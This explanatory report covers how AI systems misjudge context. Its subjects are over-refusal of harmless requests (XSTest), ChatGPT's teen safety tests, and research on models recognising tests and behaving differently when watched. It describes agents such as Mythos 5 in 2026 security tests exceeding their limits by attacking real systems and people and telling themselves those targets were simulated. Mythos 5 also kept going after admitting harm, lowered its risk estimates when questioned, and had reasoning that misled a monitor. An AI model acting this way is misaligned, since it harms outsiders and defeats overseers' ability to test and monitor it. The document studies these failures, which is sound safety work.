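A router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model guesses about the question rather than the person. GPT-5's router is meant to send hard questions to the reasoning model, but that model is worth using only when it will answer better than the fast one, so the router has to predict where the fast model will fail.

The length of a question is a poor guide to how much reasoning it needs. A one-line puzzle can require many steps, while a request to summarise a ten-page email may need hardly any reasoning. The right choice between a fast model and a slower one also changes when a developer improves the fast model, because it can then handle questions that once needed the slower one.

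Soon after GPT-5's router broke down in August 2025, OpenAI let users choose between automatic selection, a fast mode and a thinking mode, which let them correct the router directly. The breakdown itself was not a wrong guess about difficulty.

Letting users choose manually helps only those who suspect something is wrong. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may not be able to recognise a poor answer.

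For the user's sake, a router should probably choose the reasoning model even when the question is unlikely to need it. Suppose an unnecessary switch wastes 20 seconds of the user's time and a missed one causes ten minutes of extra work. By the threshold formula, the router should switch whenever the chance that the question needs the reasoning model is above about 3%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of computing. The company bears most of that cost, so if it takes its own costs into account, it will set a higher threshold than its users would choose.

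Engineers can measure routing errors without collecting personal data by sending a sample of questions to both models, grading the answers, and counting how often the router chose the worse one. No equivalent test exists for age guesses, because running another model wouldn't reveal users' real ages.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety training and filters lead chat services to refuse dangerous requests, but a harmless request can resemble a dangerous one. The system uses the words of the request and the conversation around it to tell them apart. If it classifies a request as harmful, it may refuse, give a more cautious answer or pass the request to another model. The user can usually rephrase the request or explain its purpose, but the system can't easily check the explanation.

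XSTest, published by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues in 2023, was the first benchmark for this problem. It contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe questions that resemble them, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused more than a third of the safe questions outright. These results come from early models and may not hold for current ones.

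It is often impossible to tell what a user intends from the wording of a request alone. One Common Sense Media tester posed as a 13-year-old who first wrote about harming herself and later asked how to sharpen knives for cooking. Most people who ask about sharpening knives want to cook, but her earlier messages make the question much more worrying. A filter that checked only the latest message would treat her question the same as anyone else's.

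### Misjudging who needs help

A service can also answer a request but misjudge what the user needs. Before Common Sense Media's tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 prompts about mental health called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT provided a resource for 77% of those 201 prompts before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and 74% afterwards.

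ChatGPT also gave crisis resources when none were needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed one, but ChatGPT included one in its replies to 27 of them. A needless referral does less harm than a refusal, though Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see too many will stop reading them.

ChatGPT may recognise a crisis without referring the user to a hotline. After the launch of the teenage version, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the share that encouraged the user to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The system may have recognised the same problems but followed a different rule about what to recommend. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of tests, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the teenage version.

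Testers used more than a dozen new accounts to write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The wider tests produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Common Sense Media concluded that the system relies more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation. If so, it will miss or delay the alert when a teenager describes a crisis for the first time.

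OpenAI disputes this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company said parental controls can take hours to become active and much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required. Repeating the test with every account linked a day in advance would show whether the delay explains the results.

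Other parts of the service did not seem to take the conversation into account. In a conversation where a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose the better of two replies. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating.

ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to notice when a pupil wants it to do their homework and suggest study mode instead. With study mode off, it suggested it in 91% of 80 trials but then completed the assignment in all of them, so better detection would not have prevented the failure.

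### Rules that do not depend on intent

For some subjects, OpenAI has started to rely less on guesses about intent and more on estimates of age. Infobae reported that ChatGPT would limit practical information about weapons and security systems for users under 18, even if nothing in the conversation suggested violence. A teenager with an innocent question will therefore get a restricted answer, as will an adult mistaken for a teenager. A minor mistaken for an adult will avoid the limit.

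OpenAI went further with information about past mass attacks. It announced that ChatGPT will give all users, whatever their age or purpose, less detail about the weapons attackers used and how they obtained them. Misjudging a user can't trigger this rule wrongly, but a researcher studying how to prevent such attacks will get the same limited answer as someone planning one.

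## How well can language models tell a test from real use?

Language models also guess about their own situation, including whether a conversation is real or part of a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. Recent models distinguish tests from real use better than chance, but they sometimes mistake each for the other, and some of their success comes from recognising how test questions look.

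### Why the guess matters

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. If it refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) add that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or cheat by exploiting the fact that it is being tested.

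A model that mistakes real use for a test may act as though its actions had no real consequences. For example, an agent might delete a company's files because it thinks they are fake. This became a practical concern in 2026, when agents in security tests attacked real systems. Mistaking real use for a test, or a test for real use, does harm only if the model's behaviour depends on its guess, so researchers need to measure both.

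### Three ways to measure it

Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation was a test, check its reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested, or look for the distinction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

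Researchers can ask any model whether it is being tested, but the question itself raises the possibility of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that an answer given afterwards does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was working. The model might also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has checked for this.

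Researchers can look for mentions of testing in a model's reasoning, which avoids suggesting the idea in the prompt. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched for such mentions in simulated tasks where models worked as research assistants at an AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. With reasoning off, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%.

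The models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't show that a model has concluded it is being tested. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that a model's silence doesn't show it hasn't noticed, although it uses mentions as a rough check. Its developers compared how often their model mentioned testing in safety tests and in real traffic, since a higher rate in a test suggests that the test looks artificial. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards.

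A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, can detect a distinction that never appears in the model's output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models by comparing activations after phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, the probe separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce answers that mentioned evaluation.

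This gap may exist because the models recognise tests without saying so, or because the probe responds to information that the models don't use. Real chats and benchmark questions differ in many ways, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

### How often models are right

Needham, Edkins and colleagues published the first systematic study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

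EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in 2026, updates this method. It contains 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, including published coding sessions. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, and its score is the share of answers that indicate a test. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because a set that works well for one can work poorly for another.

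The 12 models tested had AUROCs ranging from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so models released since may do better than these. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions have changed.

A model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures only whether tests get higher ratings than real use. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, and the models called them tests about half the time. Suppose one session in 100 is a test, and a model labels 90% of tests and 50% of real sessions as tests. In 1,000 sessions, it would identify nine tests correctly and mislabel 495 real sessions, so 98% of its "test" verdicts would be wrong.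 A model that hadn't been asked to judge the session might raise fewer false alarms, but the rarity of tests would still increase the share of its "test" verdicts that were wrong.

Some of these false alarms depended on which AI system was in the session. All the judges rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers then kept only the user's first message from each session and had the judge write its own reply. The ranking reversed, and the requests from the Claude sessions looked the most like tests. The judges had been responding to Claude's writing style, which doesn't show whether the user was real.

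Models also miss tests, and whether they do can depend on a small change in the question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of office work. When asked whether the likely motive was to get a task done or to measure performance, GPT-5.4 chose measurement at most 5% of the time. But it chose a benchmark more than 89% of the time when asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use. These answers are hard to explain if the model has a single fixed estimate of the context.

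Models can also interpret the same cue differently. In one office task, models were told to make a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and warned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, on the grounds that real work also gets reviewed.

### Why telling a model that it is deployed may not settle the matter

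Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told four open models in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that they were helping a real user and that the conversation was "not a test or benchmark". When the researchers asked about the conversation, the models still called it a test 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the user's message.

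The researchers used GPT-5 to write messages in two styles. One imitated AI researchers, with technical vocabulary, long and complex sentences, detailed descriptions and citations of earlier work. The other imitated ordinary users and used simpler words and sentences. Across all the models and system prompts, the research style raised the rate of "test" verdicts by 13 to 27 percentage points.

A follow-up experiment compared versions of three models with and without extended reasoning, again using the system prompt about a real user. The reasoning versions classified more of the conversations as tests.

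| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 11.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.6% | 48.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.0% | 78.2% |

The models' explanations suggest that they use completeness as a cue. Messages that all the models classified as tests tended to list every relevant consideration in one dense paragraph, like a textbook. Messages that they all classified as real had simpler vocabulary and explained a problem step by step. Qwen3-80B without reasoning treated the technical detail in a message about organising a warehouse as a sign of a real project. The reasoning version classified the same message as a test, citing the missing warehouse size and order volumes.

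These verdicts were correct, because every message was synthetic and the system prompt was untrue. The models had some reason to discount the prompt, since a tester can write such a statement as easily as a real operator can. The experiment shows that an explicit statement isn't enough to settle whether a model thinks it is being tested. It also suggests that models might misjudge a real engineer who writes a thorough specification, because it would contain many of the same cues as the simulated researchers' messages.

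### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions or neatly stated problems, whereas real users write more loosely. A model or a probe could therefore distinguish tests from real use by format alone, just as an image classifier can identify cows from the grass in the background.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the purpose and layout of prompts separately. Real requests appeared both as users wrote them and as benchmark-style questions, and test material appeared both in its usual layout and as conversation. The standard probe was trained only on real requests as written and test material in its usual layout, while a second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

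| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material as conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect layout. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it.

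The second probe looks much better, but it may have learned to detect the typical subject matter of the real requests rather than their purpose, since those requests all came from one collection. Neither probe labelled any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test, which would be surprising if either had learned to detect tests in general.

Models that answer a direct question show the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of them beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, in which layout no longer gave the answer away, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

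Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC on the chat transcripts by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. Reasoning modes made no reliable difference. This is compatible with Baek and colleagues' result because all their messages were synthetic, so a model could call more of them tests without being better at telling tests from real use.

Larger models may depend less on formatting. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to explain their verdicts. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and obviously invented details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models of about 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved remembering benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose. Stated reasons can differ from real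 ones, but the researchers also analysed which words affected the verdict in one pair of models, and the results supported the trend. Whether the trend continues in much larger commercial models is unknown, because neither Devbunova nor Nayan and colleagues tested any.

### What a realistic environment can and cannot remove

A model may recognise a test from its environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. To separate these cues, Souly and colleagues imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it might run inside an AI company. They reran tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code in this simulated environment. Because the real and simulated transcripts had the same tasks, a model could tell them apart only by the environment.

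AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that most models did worse than chance when shown one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. The best, an early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out transcripts whose task tested whether they would sabotage safety research, and they often pointed out that these tasks were more sensitive than ordinary coding work. The paper concludes that the simulated environment mostly kept models from recognising a test by its surroundings, but not by its task.

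More realistic tools and users may not stop a model from suspecting a test. If sensitive tasks are common in tests and rare in real use, a sensitive task is good evidence of a test, however convincing its setting. Souly and colleagues note that a model would probably have the same suspicion when it met such a task in real use, so the test would still predict its behaviour. Worryingly, the model would then be most likely to mistake real use for a test when the stakes were high.

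### Does the framing change behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a belief about testing affects behaviour by keeping a request fixed and changing only the stated context. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, using four open models, 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages. Telling the models that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless requests by 3.9 points.

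Monitoring alone did not explain the effect. A note that conversations were logged to improve the product raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points. Changing the note to say that a safety team reviewed the logs raised refusals by a further 4.6 points, even though the note did not mention a test.

Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Telling the models that they were being tested therefore had almost the same effect as telling them that they were not, perhaps because both suggest that the answer matters. Some models complied more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, and Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30.1 percentage points.

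The way researchers classify answers also affects the result. Of 140 combinations of model and framing in this experiment, 21 showed a significant change when a language model judged the answers, but only one did when a program searched the answers for keywords.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a pilot study with 20 items, found that some models refuse more often when the prompt describes a safety evaluation, and others when it describes a live user. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time for the evaluation, 55.0% for the live user and 47.5% when the prompt described neither. Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9 to 20 percentage points more often for the live user than for the evaluation. So did OLMo-3 before its instruction training, which suggests that this training reversed the pattern. The differences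 between model families largely disappeared when a second program judged the answers, so they need confirmation in a larger study.

A model's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks is being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests that often led it to mention testing. The model complied 57% of the time when its reasoning described a test of its abilities, such as following complex instructions, but 25% of the time when it described a test of its limits. This is a correlation, but it shows why a single rate of evaluation awareness reveals little about safety, since two models could mention tests equally often and respond in opposite ways.

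In most of these experiments, researchers told the model what its context was, which is a stronger cue than most real conversations contain. Garg and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning had only a limited effect on its behaviour.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their open models, including detection, probe scores and changes in behaviour. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The models that were best at identifying tests were the least affected by how a harmful request was framed, even after controlling for model size.

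Language models can detect tests better than chance, though unevenly and often with the help of formatting. A model that detects a test may not act on it, so a detection score cannot show how far a safety result would change in real use. Developers have to measure that change directly for each model and each kind of request.

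## Did AI agents in the 2026 security tests mistake real systems for simulated ones?

In several security tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real people and systems while describing them as parts of a simulation. These false descriptions only partly explain the attacks. In replays of the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incidents, tended to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue. It also kept attacking when it had enough information to say, if asked, that its actions would harm a real person.

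### Two kinds of test

Both sets of tests used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a target computer. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Between them, the agents broke into outsiders' systems and tried to spread harmful code, and one deceived real people to do so.

In each of the four incidents Anthropic has disclosed, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

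UK AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* says the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But agents also overstepped the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

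### The case for an honest mistake

The models in Anthropic's tests had false information about a key fact, whether their computers were offline. A person who had read that a computer was offline might also assume that any website it displayed was a copy. Much of what the models saw was invented, including the companies they had to attack.

Anthropic's internal research model, which caused one of the incidents, found mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that it was, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast for a real connection.

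According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the fictional target of Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, shared a name with a real website. When the model couldn't reach the fictional company, it found and attacked the real one.

Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. This would be a base-rate error, like that of a classifier trained on data in which a context is more common than it is in actual use. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that a website was fake and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts.

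In its first account, in July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the exercise. But it also acknowledged that an older model had sometimes continued after getting evidence that it was on the open internet. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that the company also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim.

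Contrary evidence should still have corrected the agents' belief that they were in a simulation. Even if the prompt justified 99% confidence in that belief, seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would make the real internet more likely.

This arithmetic can't rule out a simulation that perfectly copies the entire internet, because every sign would be equally likely in the copy and on the real internet. The research model settled on the theory that it was in such a copy. The best argument against this theory is that anyone is unlikely to have built one for a hacking exercise.

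### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and said it should not have relied on the models' statements alone to make such strong claims about what they believed. Its researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had seen. They showed each of its tool results to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems.

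During the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three of its actions (1%). In 72% of actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it did not address whether they were real.

The 79% and the 1% don't measure quite the same thing, because the copies had to answer a question, whereas the original model could leave the subject alone. The copies also hadn't read the false statement about internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But that statement doesn't easily explain how the original model handled its doubts. At one point, it reasoned that a site's defences looked like the real internet, and then that going ahead on a real site would be wrong. It still decided it was fairly confident it was in a simulation, and carried on.

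The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% roughly 180 actions later and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan, even though it had gathered more evidence in the meantime that it was on the real internet.

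Software twice replaced the long transcript with a summary to save space. After the first summary, the model almost stopped acknowledging any real effect, but after the second, about 40% of its answers acknowledged one. A summary contains no new observations, so the answers must have depended partly on how the transcript described the situation. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about its context, could produce a similar drift, but the researchers did not test for it.

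The model also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it conceded some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

In one such exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. Even if 5% was an honest estimate, the risk may have been too high to justify continuing. Under the threshold formula, a 5% chance means the model should have stopped if attacking a real system was more than 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning a step in an exercise, which it surely was. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness, and it would remain even if the model had weighed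 the evidence fairly.

### Evidence that changed the model's words but not its actions

Anthropic replayed parts of the run to test whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation caused the attacks. In a replay, researchers return to an earlier point in the transcript, edit what the model has seen, and let it continue. They compared replays where they added signs that the model was on the real internet, signs that it was in a simulation, or neither.

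In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when signs of the real internet were added. But it went ahead in about 45% of these replays regardless of the evidence it saw. In replays from an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it acted outside the exercise roughly 74% to 89% of the time, and the added evidence again had no clear effect.

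The model dropped its original plan only when the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the site was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never carried out the plan that way in these replays, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The line's success shows that Mythos 5 gave some weight to whether its target was real. Inconclusive evidence had much less effect. An agent in real use rarely gets a definitive statement about whether its target is real, so it needs to respond sensibly to evidence that only makes harm likely.

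### A model that investigated and a model that assumed permission

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but put more effort into checking whether its environment was simulated. When its target shut down partway through the exercise, the model wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It then wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica.

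Separate copies of this model classified 66% of the evidence from this period as real. The original had classified 31% as real, 38% as simulated, and most of the rest as ambiguous. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the error was not due to chance. When the researchers later pointed out that it had treated the two kinds of evidence differently, it always acknowledged at least some bias.

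Near the end of its run, the research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic's July account had presented this as a good sign, but replays from that point showed that the decision was unusual. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, and never did so when a fictional name replaced the real one.

The researchers then made the model's reasoning begin by stating that the target was real, and it stood down in every replay, whereas it never did when its reasoning began by stating that the internet was a simulation. This model's behaviour therefore followed the stated belief, but evidence seldom led it to the right belief. A sentence placed in a model's own reasoning influences it more strongly than anything it is likely to discover, so the 100% rate is a poor guide to how it would respond to ordinary evidence.

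In another set of replays, the research model saw only clear evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the targets in front of it, but it always searched for others that might be simulated. It was more likely to quit the exercise when the researchers gave it a command it could use to do so.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning described the company as real, and when asked, it said so in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of answers, it also said it had permission to access the company's system, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise and the name matched. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

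More evidence that the company was real made little difference. When the researchers inserted a record showing that the business was several years old, the model engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. When they added a notice to the system saying that access was forbidden, the figure fell to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information. The figure fell to zero when the model received a direct note from the operator.

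Opus 4.7 was right about one part of its context and wrong about another. On average, it gave a 25% probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. It could have tried to find out, but in replays it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, resembles this one. The model never called its surroundings simulated, but it usually assumed the machines it attacked belonged to the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running. Anthropic has not yet examined this case as closely.

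### AISI's replays

AISI was at first unsure how to interpret its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 judged that the software platform GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated two developers on the platform as part of the exercise.

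*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported replays that tested this belief. The replays started from a summary of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to attack a software project, whose maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The researchers removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. Another program imitated the internet, so the replays could not harm anyone.

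With about four clarifications, Mythos 5, when asked separately, said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications did not reduce its attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

Anthropic's single line had been more effective, possibly because the model read it immediately before acting, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that also described the attack as work in progress. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such limits in the opening instructions or in a user's message. Their result therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 would disregard a prohibition wherever it appeared.

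The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and sorted its bad arguments into 15 types. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't help distinguish a human from an agent. In some answers, it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the question.

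All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have made the maintainer seem real. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, judge whether anything Mythos 5 had learned during the attack supported this claim. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, was neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

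Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between statements and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Why newer models did better

Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

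Both organisations also built new simulated exercises instead of relying on replays. AISI created 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful act, such as using a false identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code (AISI) | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
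| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, did much better than Mythos 5 in each exercise, but how safe they look depends on the exercise. Anthropic's figures for bad behaviour are higher partly because it counted more kinds of act, and because the program running its exercise tried to provoke such behaviour.

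The low figure for Opus 4.8 offers limited reassurance, because most of its runs in AISI's exercise ended early when they reached the model's limit on text. When Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the exercise.

Anthropic attributes the improvement to training. It had prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a partly finished Mythos 5 with more tasks of this general kind. This version had a median score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.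 The comparison covered only 12 scenarios.

Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure that the newer models are better aligned. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave well) in only 2% of AISI's scenarios. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. The newer models may have held back because they recognised the test, in which case they could behave worse elsewhere.

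In Anthropic's exercise, whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first said, correctly, that its surroundings were a simulation. The models might behave better in surroundings that looked real.

Models also sometimes describe real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% that OpenAI measured in its internal use of a coding agent. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model has described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic similarly considers it worrying that a model would treat aggressive acts as acceptable in a simulation, because the model may be unable to tell when it is in one.

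### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

False statements about context can also mislead the monitors that check for misbehaviour. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

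Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a complete solution. The monitor would have caught the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm it was doing. Reasoning can reveal harm that is hard to see from actions alone, but it can also make otherwise obvious harm look innocent. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment in real time, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

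### Mistake, bias or indifference?

Given the false prompts, Anthropic's incidents plausibly began as honest mistakes. That doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more confident that it was in a simulation as contrary evidence accumulated, or why its bad arguments all supported the same conclusion.

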